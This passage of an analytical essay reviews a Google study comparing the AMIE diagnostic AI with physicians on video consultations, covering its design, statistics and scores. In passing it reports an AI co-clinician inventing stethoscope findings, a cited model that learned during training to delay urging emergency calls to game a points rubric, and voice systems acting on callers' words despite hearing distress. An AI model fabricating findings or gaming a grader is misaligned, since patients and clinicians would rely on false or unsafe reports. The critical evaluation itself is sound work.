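Nagda and colleagues accept most of these criticisms. They write that the simulated patient behaves a little differently from run to run, that the auto-rater is not fully consistent, and that its scores may not match those of physicians. They consider the tests good for comparing one version of AMIE with another but "not a suitable replacement for rigorous randomized studies" with people. That seems right to me. An auto-rater that scores too generously would do so for every version, so the 16-point gap between the full system and the Talker is better evidence than the 87% score. The clips are a better test of how well AMIE sees, because it had to process real video.

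### Noticing a problem and doing nothing about it

In some of the automated tests, AMIE correctly detected a problem but didn't act on it. In an example from Nagda and colleagues, it detected poor audio but didn't ask the patient to fix it. On a real call, this could lead it to mishear a drug's name. Such failures may have contributed to the low score for call setup, since under the taxonomy the system should ask for better light or clearer sound before it interprets anything.

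The clip test can also hide such failures. When a patient suddenly coughs, AMIE can get credit for mentioning the cough in either its spoken reply or its internal reasoning. If AMIE mentions it only in its reasoning, that shows AMIE detected the cough, but the patient would hear nothing about it.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, measured this gap in four commercial voice systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. They wrote three phone calls in which the caller's tone of voice can conflict with their words. In the first, the system plays an emergency dispatcher who rings back after a dropped call, and the caller insists, either calmly or while crying, that it was an accident and everything is fine. In the second, a bank customer approves a transfer of $8,400 in a calm or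 a frightened voice. In the third, someone agrees to volunteer at a food drive, either sincerely or with heavy sarcasm.

Each system took each version of each call five times. All four ended the call with the crying person every time, as they did with the calm one. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 calls and signed up the sarcastic volunteer in all 20.

To check whether the systems could detect the emotion, the researchers played them the caller's opening words and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four usually answered correctly. The larger Qwen model got every answer right, but it behaved on the phone just like the others. The smaller Qwen model did have trouble distinguishing the emotions, and described the calm bank customer as frightened in all 20 attempts.

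Extra instructions helped in only one of the three situations. When the researchers told the systems not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the customer sounded under pressure, Gemini stopped the frightened customer's transfer in all five calls, and GPT Realtime 2 and the larger Qwen model each did so in four of five. With a similar instruction to the dispatcher, the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still ended the call in 19 of 20 cases. A milder instruction, to pay close attention to how the customer sounded, led GPT Realtime 2 to stop three of five transfers in the frightened voice and three of five in the calm one. It had become more likely to stop transfers in general, but no better at telling the two customers apart.

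This was a small study, with one script per situation and computer-generated voices. Five human listeners recognised the intended emotion in every emotional clip, so the voices were convincing enough. A stronger objection is that the dispatcher's instructions described the call as short and routine, which may have encouraged the systems to end it quickly. But the recruiter's instructions included listening for whether the caller really wanted to help, and the systems still enrolled the sarcastic caller.

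AMIE is not one of the four systems, and its separate Perception agent should help with this problem. That agent's task resembles the direct question that most of these systems answered well. However, AMIE's agents rely on written instructions to work together, and Bartelds and colleagues found that instructions can change what a system says more easily than what it does. If a tearful patient tells AMIE that she is coping, replying "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" would do little good if AMIE then moved on to her allergies without asking whether she is safe.

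Bartelds and colleagues also point out that such failures don't show up in a transcript, where the caller says that everything is fine and the dispatcher politely says goodbye. Captions in AMIE's simulated consultations add visual signs to the written record, so a grader can see when AMIE ignores a wince, but a trembling voice would need a caption too. The physicians who scored the August study had recordings as well as transcripts, so they could hear how a patient sounded.

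## How the comparison with physicians was designed

For the comparison with physicians, Google replaced the simulated patients and automated graders with people. Fifteen professional patient actors shared the 300 consultations, and the same actor played each scenario with AMIE (Video), AMIE (Text) and a physician. Ten physicians took part, each seeing about ten patients. The actor and one of 20 clinical evaluators rated each conversation.

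Every patient, played by an actor, saw all three in random order, whereas in most drug trials chance decides which patients get the drug. An actor performing the same case for the third time has already heard most of the questions and may answer more smoothly. Random ordering spreads that advantage fairly evenly among the three over 100 scenarios, but not within any one scenario.

### The cases

A Canadian organisation that prepares OSCE exams wrote the cases, and US board-certified physicians checked them. The cases cover the heart and lungs; the abdomen; the head, eyes, ears, nose and throat; the nervous system and mental health; and the muscles and joints. According to US government guidance on telehealth, a doctor can usefully examine all of these by video. The writers also included visible or audible signs and opportunities for a guided examination, though many real callers, such as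 someone with a urinary infection, have little to show on camera.

For each body area, the team prepared two cases in which the complaint had gone away before the call, so these make up at most a tenth of the study. Without such cases, a system that always diagnosed a disease would look good. Tu and colleagues, who had ten such cases among their 159, pointed out that assessing patients in primary care mostly means ruling disease out. The August study has too few healthy patients to show much about how often AMIE would alarm people who have nothing wrong with them.

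Besides patients with skin disease, Nagda and colleagues left out several other large groups, who together account for much of a general doctor's appointments. They excluded breast and genital problems because these would have required intimate examinations of the actors. They excluded annual check-ups and routine follow-up of chronic illness because these offered too little scope for a differential diagnosis. The study also had no children, pregnant women or hospital inpatients.

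Even the cases that actors can portray may differ from real consultations. An actor will wince when the script calls for it, but a real patient may hide the pain or be too ill to sit up for the camera.

Each actor played a patient of their own sex. The actors were between 20 and 75 years old, but half were roughly 40 or younger. Nagda and colleagues note that it was hard to represent illnesses that mostly affect older people, such as severe heart disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Older patients are also more likely to have several illnesses at once, poor hearing or trouble with the video software, all of which would make the consultation harder for both AMIE and a doctor.

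### Maria Lopez's stomach ache

The team published one scenario in full. The patient, Maria Lopez, is a 38-year-old office administrator in New York. She begins by telling the doctor she has had a dull, constant ache in her upper stomach for about a week. She feels sick, burps a lot and thinks the discomfort is worse after meals, and she is starting to worry about it.

The actor gives the rest only if asked. The pain burns. Coffee and spicy food make it worse, and antacids help a little. She drinks two or three cups of coffee a day and has been eating more pizza and fried takeaways because she is busy. Most importantly, she has taken ibuprofen almost every day for two weeks because of a sore knee. Ibuprofen, like other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), can irritate or damage the stomach lining.

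If the doctor asks about signs of something more dangerous, the patient says she hasn't vomited blood, passed black stools, lost weight or had a fever. She worries that this could be an ulcer or cancer, and wants to know whether she needs an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach with a camera on a flexible tube.

The script includes physical directions. The actor speaks in a calm, slightly tired voice and sometimes holds her upper belly. If the doctor asks where it hurts, she points just below the breastbone. She rubs her stomach when she talks about food and grimaces slightly when she describes the nausea. She mustn't overdo the pain.

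The correct diagnosis is gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. The scenario lists a peptic ulcer and functional dyspepsia (indigestion with no visible cause) as plausible alternatives. The patient should stop or cut down on ibuprofen, use acetaminophen (paracetamol) for her knee, start a drug that reduces stomach acid, and change her diet. She needs no urgent tests, and the doctor should check on her in two to four weeks.

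Her case-specific rubric divides its 20 points as follows.

| Area | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| History | 6 | Asking about the pain, what affects it, other symptoms, medicines, warning signs, and past or family illness |
| Perception and examination | 4 | Seeing where she points, assessing her discomfort, checking for tiredness or paleness, noting that she isn't in severe distress |
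| Reasoning | 4 | Recognising probable gastritis (2) and ruling out urgent conditions (2) |
| Treatment | 4 | Dealing with the ibuprofen, starting the acid-reducing drug, giving dietary advice, planning follow-up |
| Communication | 2 | Explaining the likely cause, and giving reassurance with clear instructions for home |

Evaluators could give full, half or no credit for each item.

This case is straightforward, like much of what general doctors see. When the doctor asks about medicines, the actor mentions the ibuprofen and asks whether it could be making things worse. The checklist gives points for thoroughness as well as for the right answer, so a doctor who asked about medicines, diagnosed gastritis and stopped the ibuprofen within three minutes might have solved the patient's problem but lost half the points.

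The perception points are the hardest to award fairly. An evaluator can hear a doctor ask about weight loss, but can't tell whether the doctor has noticed that the patient isn't in severe distress unless the doctor mentions it during the call or writes it in the questionnaire afterwards. Many doctors would see that Maria looks reasonably well and not mention it. A system built to keep a list of its observations probably has an advantage on these points, even when the observation makes no difference to her care.

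Top-1 accuracy can be similarly strict. If a patient has gastritis, a doctor who lists peptic ulcer first and gastritis second is counted as wrong, even though the initial treatment would be much the same and telling the two apart with confidence would usually take an endoscopy.

### From grades to percentages

The evaluators also scored every consultation on about three dozen general measures. Many came from the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), which the UK's Royal College of Physicians uses to test doctors. Others covered how well the doctor built a relationship with the patient, and whether the diagnoses, tests and treatments were appropriate. The patient actors had their own 29 questions, some from the UK General Medical Council's patient feedback questionnaire.

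Most of these measures have five grades, which the team converted to percentages, with the lowest grade as 0% and the highest as 100%. If all 100 consultations earned the fourth grade out of five, the published score would be 75%, so a score of 75% doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of them went badly. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the treatment was appropriate, 75% means 75 consultations out of 100. On the checklists, it means three-quarters of the available points.

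Two of the general measures apply specifically to video. One covers how well the doctor used the picture and sound to gather information. The other covers how far the doctor "partnered" with the patient on a physical examination. For this second measure, evaluators are told to consider whether the doctor requested movements or home measurements, such as blood pressure, and confirmed the findings aloud. They give credit for examining the patient, but aren't asked to judge whether the examination was necessary. Nagda and colleagues accept that researchers still need to find out which of these examinations are worth the patient's time and effort.

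Google's earlier video study supports using checklists alongside general scales. Shah and colleagues had two people each play the patient in the same ten scenarios and score the doctors and two AI systems. They then measured how closely the two sets of rankings agreed using Kendall's tau-b, which equals 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.92 for the total checklist score, but only 0.14 for how clearly the doctor explained things and slightly below zero for how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the consultations, since the two people had separate conversations. The low agreement is still a reason to put more weight on whether a doctor asked about medicines than on whether one evaluator thought the explanation was clear.

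### Could the differences be luck?

The statistical analysis compares scores within each scenario, so AMIE's consultation with Maria Lopez is compared only with a doctor's consultation with the same patient. A Friedman test first checks whether the three versions differ at all. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test then compares them in pairs.

Suppose AMIE beats the doctor by 4, 3 and 2 points in three scenarios, loses by 1 point in a fourth and ties in a fifth. The Wilcoxon test drops the tie and ranks the other four differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest. AMIE's wins have ranks 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9, while the doctor's win has rank 1. If neither were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). Four scenarios are therefore too few to show that AMIE is better,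 but an equally uneven split over 100 scenarios would be very hard to attribute to luck.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. With around 70 measures, that rule would produce three or four significant differences on average even if AMIE and the doctors were equally good at everything. Nagda and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Roughly, they rank the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply each by the number of tests divided by its rank. In a set of 20 tests, a p-value of 0.001 ranked first becomes 0.02 and is still significant, while a p-value of 0.02 ranked third becomes about 0.13 and is not. The correction is meant to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the differences called significant are flukes.

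The team also calculated a range around each score, called a 95% confidence interval. To do this, they drew 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to set the interval.

The p-values and confidence intervals account for how much the results might change with different scenarios, but not with different physicians. Only ten physicians took part in the comparison, so two who were unusually weak or unusually good could have affected about a fifth of the physicians' calls.

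The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that AMIE and the doctors were equal. To show that, researchers would normally decide in advance how large a shortfall would be acceptable, then test whether the true shortfall is smaller. Nagda and colleagues tested for differences instead, so on some measures "on par" means only that they found no significant difference.

### Ten doctors and their examiners

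The ten consulting physicians averaged 4.5 years of experience after residency, with a range of one to nine. Eight were board-certified in family medicine and two in internal medicine. The team chose them partly for their experience of telemedicine or urgent care. The physicians practised with the study's video software in a pilot.

Nagda and colleagues call this group "broadly representative of US PCPs". That may be fair for their training, since the group included graduates of US medical schools, osteopathic schools and foreign medical schools. It is harder to accept for their experience, because they had all practised for less than ten years, while many doctors practise for thirty. More experienced doctors aren't necessarily better, and younger ones may be more comfortable on video, but the study can't show how AMIE would compare with mid-career or late-career doctors.

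The doctors may also have done better than they would on an ordinary day because, as Shah and colleagues note, physicians tend to perform closer to their best when they know they are being assessed. Researchers have found gaps in everyday care by sending actors posing as patients to doctors who weren't told.

The evaluators had much more experience, averaging about 15 years, with at least eight each. Specialists did the scoring in earlier AMIE studies, but Nagda and colleagues used primary care physicians because they considered generalists better suited to judge a primary care consultation. This avoids holding generalists to a specialist's standard, although a cardiologist, for example, might notice mistakes about the heart that a generalist would miss.

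Each evaluator saw the full scenario, including the correct answers, along with the recording, transcript and questionnaire. All three versions of a scenario were scored in random order by the same evaluator, so an evaluator's strictness largely cancels out when the analysis compares AMIE's scores with the doctor's.

Only one evaluator scored each consultation, so it is unknown how often another physician would have disagreed. Tu and colleagues had three specialists score each consultation and used the majority verdict or the median score. Shah and colleagues recommended using several reviewers in future video studies. One evaluator's unusual opinions would affect only about five of the 100 scenarios in the August study, so such quirks should partly balance out. Adding evaluators would not correct a preference that most of them share, perhaps for long and orderly explanations.

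### A voice without a face

Nagda and colleagues didn't tell the evaluators who had conducted each video consultation, but they acknowledge that AMIE's synthetic voice was audibly different from a person's and describe the study as only partially blinded. Blinding is easier in a text chat, where there is no voice to identify AMIE. Tu and colleagues instructed both AMIE and the doctors not to reveal whether they were human, and Liévin and colleagues also used a blinded design in the three-visit study.

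It isn't clear whether being able to tell AMIE from the physicians led evaluators to favor one or the other. An evaluator who distrusts AI might score AMIE harshly, while one who expected very little might be impressed by ordinary competence. The actors could also tell them apart. Nagda and colleagues cite Reis and colleagues, who found in 2026 that people describe their symptoms less well when they believe they are talking to a chatbot. The scripts should limit that effect because they fix the facts, but they don't fix the actors' opinions of how caring the doctor was.

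Written records make blinding easier. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played the patients by chat, and a separate panel of 15 psychiatrists scored transcripts and clinical reports from which the researchers had removed signs of AI authorship. Google couldn't have scored everything this way, because the evaluators needed to watch the examinations and hear the patients. But a second group could have scored the diagnoses and treatment plans from the questionnaires alone, with the answers in a uniform format. That group might still have recognized AMIE by its writing style, though less reliably than by its voice.

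The doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face and the team did not want a doctor's appearance to influence the ratings. This made the doctors' calls more like AMIE's but less realistic. Patients normally see their doctor on a video call, and a nod or a concerned look can help build trust. Nagda and colleagues warn readers to bear this in mind when interpreting the ratings for rapport and partnership.

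The doctors could see their patients, but their own cameras were off, which may also have made examinations harder. Most doctors would explain the pronator drift test by holding out their own arms, but in this study they had to describe the position in words, as AMIE always does.

Alphabet funded the study, and Nagda and colleagues disclose that authors employed by the company may own its stock. The case writers, actors and evaluators came from outside the company, which offers some protection against bias in individual scores. Alphabet's interest is more of a concern in design decisions, such as which doctors to recruit and what should earn points on the checklists. Some of those decisions helped the doctors, who could speak to their patients instead of typing as in the earlier AMIE studies, but others may have helped AMIE. In the gastritis case, for example, a fifth of the points are for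 perception and examination, and a checklist that gave more weight to treatment could have produced a different overall score from the same consultation.

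## How AMIE scored against physicians

AMIE (Video) earned 83% of the available points on the case-specific rubrics (95% confidence interval 81% to 86%), and the physicians earned 68% (64% to 72%). On a 20-point checklist, that is a lead of about three points per consultation. Nagda and colleagues also report significantly higher scores for AMIE in each of the checklist's five areas.

The overall score depends on how many points each area carries, and the team published those weights only for the gastritis scenario. Applying them to the average scores from all 100 scenarios gives the results below. History, for example, carries 6 points, so scores of 86% and 78% become 5.16 and 4.68, a lead of 0.48 points.

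| Area | Points | AMIE (Video) | Physicians | AMIE's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 6 | 86% | 78% | 0.48 |
| Perception and examination | 4 | 74% | 47% | 1.08 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 90% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Treatment | 4 | 79% | 67% | 0.48 |
| Communication | 2 | 85% | 68% | 0.34 |
| Total | 20 | 16.58 | 13.64 | 2.94 |

The totals are about 16.6 and 13.6 points, or 83% and 68%, the same as the published overall scores. The gastritis case therefore seems fairly typical, though weights may differ in other scenarios.

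Perception and examination accounts for a fifth of the available points but about 1.1 points of AMIE's 3-point lead. Without that area, AMIE would score about 85% and the doctors about 74%, both higher than before because it was the weakest area for both. If a reader thinks the checklists overvalue examinations by video, leaving the area out reduces the 15-percentage-point gap by only about three percentage points. AMIE led in all five areas, so no weighting of them would put the doctors ahead. Its lead would be 8 percentage points if only history counted and 27 if only perception and examination did.

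AMIE also averaged higher than the doctors on 35 of the 36 general measures and tied on the other, and 26 of the differences were statistically significant. The widest gaps were again in the use of video. AMIE scored 72% for guiding patients through a physical examination, compared with 39% for the doctors, and 77% for using the picture and sound to gather information, compared with 51%. On these two scales, 25% corresponds to "poor", 50% to "fair" and 75% to "good".

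Evaluators also rated AMIE higher than the physicians on empathy (82% vs. 71%) and active listening (82% vs. 68%), but the patient actors' ratings of empathy did not differ significantly between the two.

### Diagnosis

AMIE's top-1 accuracy was 91% and the doctors' was 77%, a difference that only just reached significance (adjusted p = 0.039). The difference in top-3 accuracy, 98% for AMIE and 90% for the doctors, was not significant (p = 0.179).

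The doctors failed to put the correct condition first in 23% of cases, but in more than half of those (13% of all cases) they listed it second or third. AMIE listed it second or third in 7% of all cases. Some of these ordering errors would hardly matter, such as confusing the order of peptic ulcer and gastritis, but others could matter a great deal, such as ranking acid reflux above a heart attack.

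The remaining cases are more worrying, because doctors who leave the correct condition out of their first three diagnoses may never test for it. The doctors left it out in 10% of cases and AMIE in 2%, but these percentages represent only a handful of consultations, too few to rule out chance.

Evaluators also graded the lists as a whole. For the appropriateness of the diagnoses, AMIE scored 89% and the doctors scored 80%. For comprehensiveness, AMIE scored 88% and the doctors scored 73%. Both differences were significant. The gap was larger for comprehensiveness, which is easier for a language model than for a doctor who has to type each additional possibility.

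### Treatment and safety

AMIE did at least as well as the doctors on all seven yes-or-no questions about the quality and safety of the management plan, but none of the differences was significant.

| Evaluators judged that the clinician | AMIE (Video) | Physicians | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended appropriate tests | 93% | 82% | 0.089 |
| Avoided inappropriate tests | 88% | 79% | 0.149 |
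| Recommended appropriate treatment | 87% | 76% | 0.089 |
| Avoided inappropriate treatment | 90% | 82% | 0.189 |
| Gave appropriate advice on escalating care | 91% | 83% | 0.191 |
| Planned appropriate follow-up | 94% | 92% | 0.737 |
| Avoided fabricated information | 93% | 93% | 1.0 |

These results look weaker than the rest partly because yes-or-no answers contain less information than five-grade ratings. If an evaluator judges both treatments appropriate, the scenario counts as a tie and the Wilcoxon test drops it, even if one plan was much better. AMIE's lead of 11 percentage points on appropriate treatment wasn't significant, but its 11-point lead (79% against 68%) on a five-grade measure of the whole management plan was. Among the general measures, AMIE scored significantly better on 25 of the 27 with five grades and on one of the nine yes-or-no measures, top-1 accuracy.

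AMIE's clearer lead on the five-grade questions may also reflect evaluators' general impressions, which a graded scale leaves more room for. An evaluator who likes AMIE's orderly explanations might give it a four instead of a three on many questions, but is less likely to call a wrong drug the right one. If so, the yes-or-no answers would be the better guide to clinical quality, and AMIE's lead on those is less certain.

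*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an early report on AMIE's first large comparison with doctors by text, found similar results for some of these questions. Specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 28 of 32 measures. The four exceptions were escalation, follow-up, avoiding inappropriate treatment and avoiding fabricated information, none of which showed a significant difference in the August study either. AMIE's advantage over doctors has been clearer in conversation and diagnosis than on these four measures.

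Evaluators found fabricated information in about 7% of cases for both AMIE and the doctors, but the kinds of fabrication could differ. The AI co-clinician, for example, reported stethoscope findings that nobody had obtained. A doctor might note that the patient's belly was soft when nobody had pressed on it. Nagda and colleagues don't break the cases down, so it isn't known whose fabrications were more dangerous.

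### What "on par" means

Google described these results in several ways. Nagda and colleagues write that evaluators rated AMIE (Video) "on par or better" than the doctors. Palepu and Schaekermann describe AMIE as "on par with PCPs" in history-taking, diagnosis, management and communication, and claim a significant advantage only in observation and examination. In Google's shorter announcement, Palepu says evaluators assessed AMIE "favorably".

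AMIE scored significantly higher than the physicians on all five areas of the checklists, on top-1 accuracy and on most of the five-grade scales, so "on par" understates its results on many measures. Readers of Palepu and Schaekermann's summary could easily miss that evaluators gave AMIE better grades for communication.

For the other measures, "on par" is too strong, because the study didn't test for equivalence. A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small to detect a difference (Axelsson, 2025, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*). A test of equivalence or non-inferiority would compare the confidence interval for the difference with a margin chosen in advance.

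AMIE and the doctors fabricated information at the same rate, in 100 consultations each. If the two sets of consultations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points in AMIE's favor to 7 in the doctors'. The study would therefore not satisfy a health service that required AMIE to fabricate information in at most 5 more consultations per 100 than doctors do. It would satisfy a limit of 10 more per 100, but most patients would consider a difference that large important. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,250 consultations with AMIE and as many with doctors.

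A study can miss a real difference because its sample is too small. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a study may also lack "assay sensitivity", meaning that its set-up could not reveal a difference even if one existed. Most patient actors gave AMIE and the doctors little reason to invent anything. Harder cases, with poor sound or a patient who insists on knowing what is in their lungs, might have shown a difference between the two.

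Axelsson also warns that matching a standard means little unless the standard is credible and the people applying it can do so properly. For AMIE, the standard was ten doctors with one to nine years of experience, working with their cameras off. If those conditions held the doctors back, AMIE could match or beat them more easily than it could in an ordinary video clinic.

### Why the doctors rarely examined anyone

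Part of AMIE's lead comes from how it handled physical examinations. Nagda and colleagues observed that AMIE guided patients through them step by step, while the doctors often relied on questions. They suggest that the doctors were following habits from the clinic, where they would examine patients themselves and have little need to coach them.

Other research makes this plausible. Clinicians interviewed for *Factors Influencing How Providers Assess the Appropriateness of Video Visits* mostly described learning to work by video as "just figuring it out". One primary care clinician said that doctors normally see how fast a patient gets up and moves around, but on video they have to remember to ask the patient to walk. In a comparison of 200 visits described in *A Systematic Review of Telehealth Applications in Endocrinology*, ten clinicians recorded far fewer parts of the physical examination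 for new diabetes patients seen remotely than for those seen in person.

The doctors' low scores may therefore reflect how doctors behave on real video calls. If so, the comparison is more relevant to current practice, but the gap reflects habits more than ability. A doctor who scored 39% for guiding examinations might do much better with a short list of suggested movements on the screen. Comparing AMIE with doctors who had such a list would be a useful and inexpensive follow-up.

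It is also unclear how much patients lose when a doctor skips these examinations. *Telehealth Clinical Appropriateness and Quality* questions whether remote care should try to reproduce the traditional examination at all, since the accuracy and value of many of its findings are in doubt. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write OSCE checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much weight to give them, especially for physical examinations. A different group of experts could therefore have written quite different perception items for the same 100 patients.

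### Thoroughness and the checklist

Checklists tend to favor whoever asks the most questions. Experienced doctors often recognise a familiar pattern after a few answers, then check only what could prove them wrong. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues raised this problem in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999). Later studies, however, found that on most tasks checklists distinguish junior from senior trainees about as well as general ratings do.

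AMIE also did better on the general ratings. Evaluators who considered each management plan as a whole preferred AMIE's. AMIE also put the correct diagnosis first more often (top-1 accuracy), a measure that gives no credit for asking extra questions. Thoroughness probably explains some of the checklist gap, but it can't easily explain the higher accuracy unless the extra questions helped AMIE reach the correct diagnosis, in which case they were worth asking.

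Nagda and colleagues add that AMIE's calls were slightly shorter on average than the doctors' (8.9 minutes versus 9.3), even though AMIE paused for two or three seconds before most replies. They consider this notable because longer appointments tend to make patients more satisfied. Longer calls therefore don't explain AMIE's higher scores. But the similar call lengths don't show that every question was useful, or that the doctors' small talk was a waste of time.

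AMIE's developers had also prepared it for this kind of exam by refining its instructions using other scenarios with similar checklists. The doctors had a practice round of 20 scenarios, mainly to get used to the study and its software.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that any team that tries many versions of a system and keeps whichever an automated grader scores highest is fitting the system to the grader, even if it never retrains the model. Scores can then keep rising while the quality of care stays the same or falls. The researchers recommend a final test on cases not used in development, with a standard for success set in advance and independent assessors who don't know which system they are judging.

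The August study meets some of these conditions. The 100 scenarios were new, and the evaluators were outside physicians instead of a language model. However, the evaluators could hear which voice was synthetic, and the team set no non-inferiority margin. New scenarios also don't remove any advantage gained from practice on the same style of checklist, and they don't help if that style rewards something that matters less in practice.

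The 20-scenario pilot gives a little evidence on whether AMIE's voice affected the scores. An auto-rater that received only transcripts and written reports gave AMIE (Video) 80% and doctors on video 69%, a gap of 11 points compared with 15 in the main study. Reactions to AMIE's synthetic voice are therefore unlikely to fully explain its lead. But the auto-rater was Gemini 3 Flash, and Abou Mrad and colleagues note that such systems are known to favor longer answers and their own model family. Doctors on video outscored AMIE in only one checklist area, treatment in the pilot (68% to 63%), and with so few cases that could easily be luck.

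### A diagnosis with several drafts

The diagnosis scores come from the written questionnaire, for which AMIE combined several drafts after the call. That is reasonable for judging what AMIE could deliver to a clinic, where a report that arrives a minute after the call would still be useful.

It is less helpful for judging the consultation itself, because the drafting may have improved on what the patient heard. The doctors could also think again before filling in the form, but they were unlikely to write four versions of a ten-item list between consultations.

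Two more analyses would help to separate these effects. Evaluators could score the diagnosis that AMIE gave aloud during the call. The team could also repeat a check by Tu and colleagues, who had AMIE diagnose patients from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. If AMIE did as well from those transcripts as from its own, the doctors must have gathered enough information but used it less well. The checklist scores offer some support for this, since AMIE led by 8 percentage points on history and 14 on reasoning.

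### Ten doctors

The other main reservation is that the statistical tests didn't account for which of the ten doctors each patient saw. A doctor who never asks about medicines will lose points with patient after patient, so that doctor's consultations are not independent pieces of evidence about doctors in general.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI tool in real primary care visits, allowed for this by grouping visits by clinician in its statistical model, so that one clinician's habits didn't count as many separate findings.

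By a rough calculation, such an adjustment to AMIE's results might make the confidence interval for the doctors' average score about 1.4 times as wide. This assumes that a tenth of the variation in the doctors' scores comes from lasting differences between doctors. With ten patients each, the variance of their average score is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be if all 100 consultations were independent, and the interval widens by the square root of that.

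For the overall checklist score, the doctors' interval would grow from 64–72% to roughly 62–74%, still well below AMIE's. For top-1 accuracy, it would grow from 68–85% to about 65–89%, overlapping more with AMIE's 85–96%. The assumed tenth is a guess, but AMIE's lead on the overall checklist score would hold even if the true figure were much larger. Its lead in top-1 accuracy has a p-value of 0.039, so a little more uncertainty could make it statistically insignificant. AMIE's lead on the checklists is much more secure than its lead in putting the right diagnosis first.

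The simplest check would be to publish the results for each doctor. If AMIE had outscored all ten on their own patients, luck would be a poor explanation, since ten fair coin tosses have only a 1 in 512 chance of all landing the same way. If it had beaten seven and lost to three, it would be worth finding out what those three did differently.

Nagda and colleagues defend the comparison mainly by arguing that it was fairer than the earlier text studies because the doctors no longer had to type. That is a real improvement, and AMIE still scored higher than the doctors.

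### Mistakes the evaluators saw

Some of the optional written comments that evaluators added to their scores describe AMIE's errors. It missed visual signs in some consultations, and in others it failed to correct patients who performed a movement wrongly, such as the patient who moved the left knee when the right one hurt.

An error like that can be worse than skipping the examination. If AMIE mistakes a patient's healthy left knee for the painful right one, it may record that the right knee bends normally, and a doctor who reads the report later has no reason to doubt it. AMIE could earn credit for requesting the movement and confirming the finding aloud even if it examined the wrong leg, so a score of 72% for guiding examinations doesn't mean its findings were correct 72% of the time.

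DHInsights' *What happens when AI diagnostic tools start hearing and seeing patients?* (2026) describes a more successful examination of a patient with neck and shoulder pain. AMIE asked him to turn his head, and the Perception agent recorded that the movement was restricted and that his face showed discomfort. AMIE then asked him to raise his arms and detected that he couldn't do so as instructed. These observations supported a diagnosis of muscle strain. AMIE correctly treated the failed movement as a finding, whereas in the knee examination it missed that the patient had made a different movement from the one it requested.

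Evaluators also reported cases in which AMIE gave no advice about warning signs. This advice matters particularly in remote care because the patient is at home when the call ends. For example, black stools or vomited blood in someone with suspected gastritis can mean a bleeding stomach and need urgent attention, but a patient who hasn't been told this may wait for the follow-up appointment two weeks later.

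A checklist that adds up points can make this kind of omission look minor. In the gastritis case, a single point covers both reassurance and clear instructions for home, so a clinician who left out the instructions but did everything else could score 95%. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a model exploited this sort of scoring during training. It learned to delay decisive instructions, such as calling emergency services, because it could recover the lost points by adding other advice. AMIE (Video) was not trained that way, but it could still have scored 83% by doing many small things right while occasionally failing at something serious.

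Nagda and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so it's unclear whether the doctors forgot warning signs more or less often than AMIE did. The yes-or-no questions give some idea of how common mistakes were. Evaluators found inappropriate treatment in 10% of AMIE's cases and 18% of the doctors', and inappropriate advice about escalating care in 9% and 17%. These figures don't distinguish a needless vitamin supplement from a drug that could cause a dangerous reaction, or an unnecessary trip to the clinic from a missed heart attack.

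## What video added to text chat

Every patient actor in the August study also consulted AMIE (Text), which could not see or hear them. The same evaluators scored it on the same measures, so comparing the two versions shows how much the live call helps. Nagda and colleagues found a clear gain overall, with AMIE (Video) earning 83% of the checklist points and AMIE (Text) earning 75%. The two versions were almost equal in diagnosis. AMIE (Video) put the correct condition first in 91% of cases and AMIE (Text) did so in 90%.

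Most of the difference in checklist points comes from one area, as the weights from the gastritis case show.

| Area | Points | AMIE (Video) | AMIE (Text) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 6 | 86% | 85% | 0.06 |
| Perception and examination | 4 | 74% | 41% | 1.32 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 90% | 87% | 0.12 |
| Treatment | 4 | 79% | 78% | 0.04 |
| Communication | 2 | 85% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Total | 20 | 16.58 | 14.94 | 1.64 |

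Perception and examination accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between AMIE (Video) and AMIE (Text), and it is the only one of the five areas with a statistically significant difference. If that area were excluded, AMIE (Video) would score about 85% and AMIE (Text) about 83%.

The 36 general measures follow the same pattern. AMIE (Video) scored significantly higher on 5 of them, including the two about using video and examining the patient. There were no significant differences on the 12 measures of diagnosis, treatment and safety.

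Video seems to explain little of AMIE's lead over the doctors in diagnosis, because AMIE (Text) named the correct condition first more often than doctors who could see and hear the patient (90% versus 77%). Nagda and colleagues tested each group only against AMIE (Video), so they give no p-value for this comparison.

### Examination points without a camera

AMIE (Text) scored 41% on perception and examination, and the doctors on video scored 47%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. AMIE (Text) scored higher than the doctors on guiding patients through a physical examination, 51% to 39%. It had no access to video, but evaluators still gave it 30% for its use of live video, slightly better than "poor".

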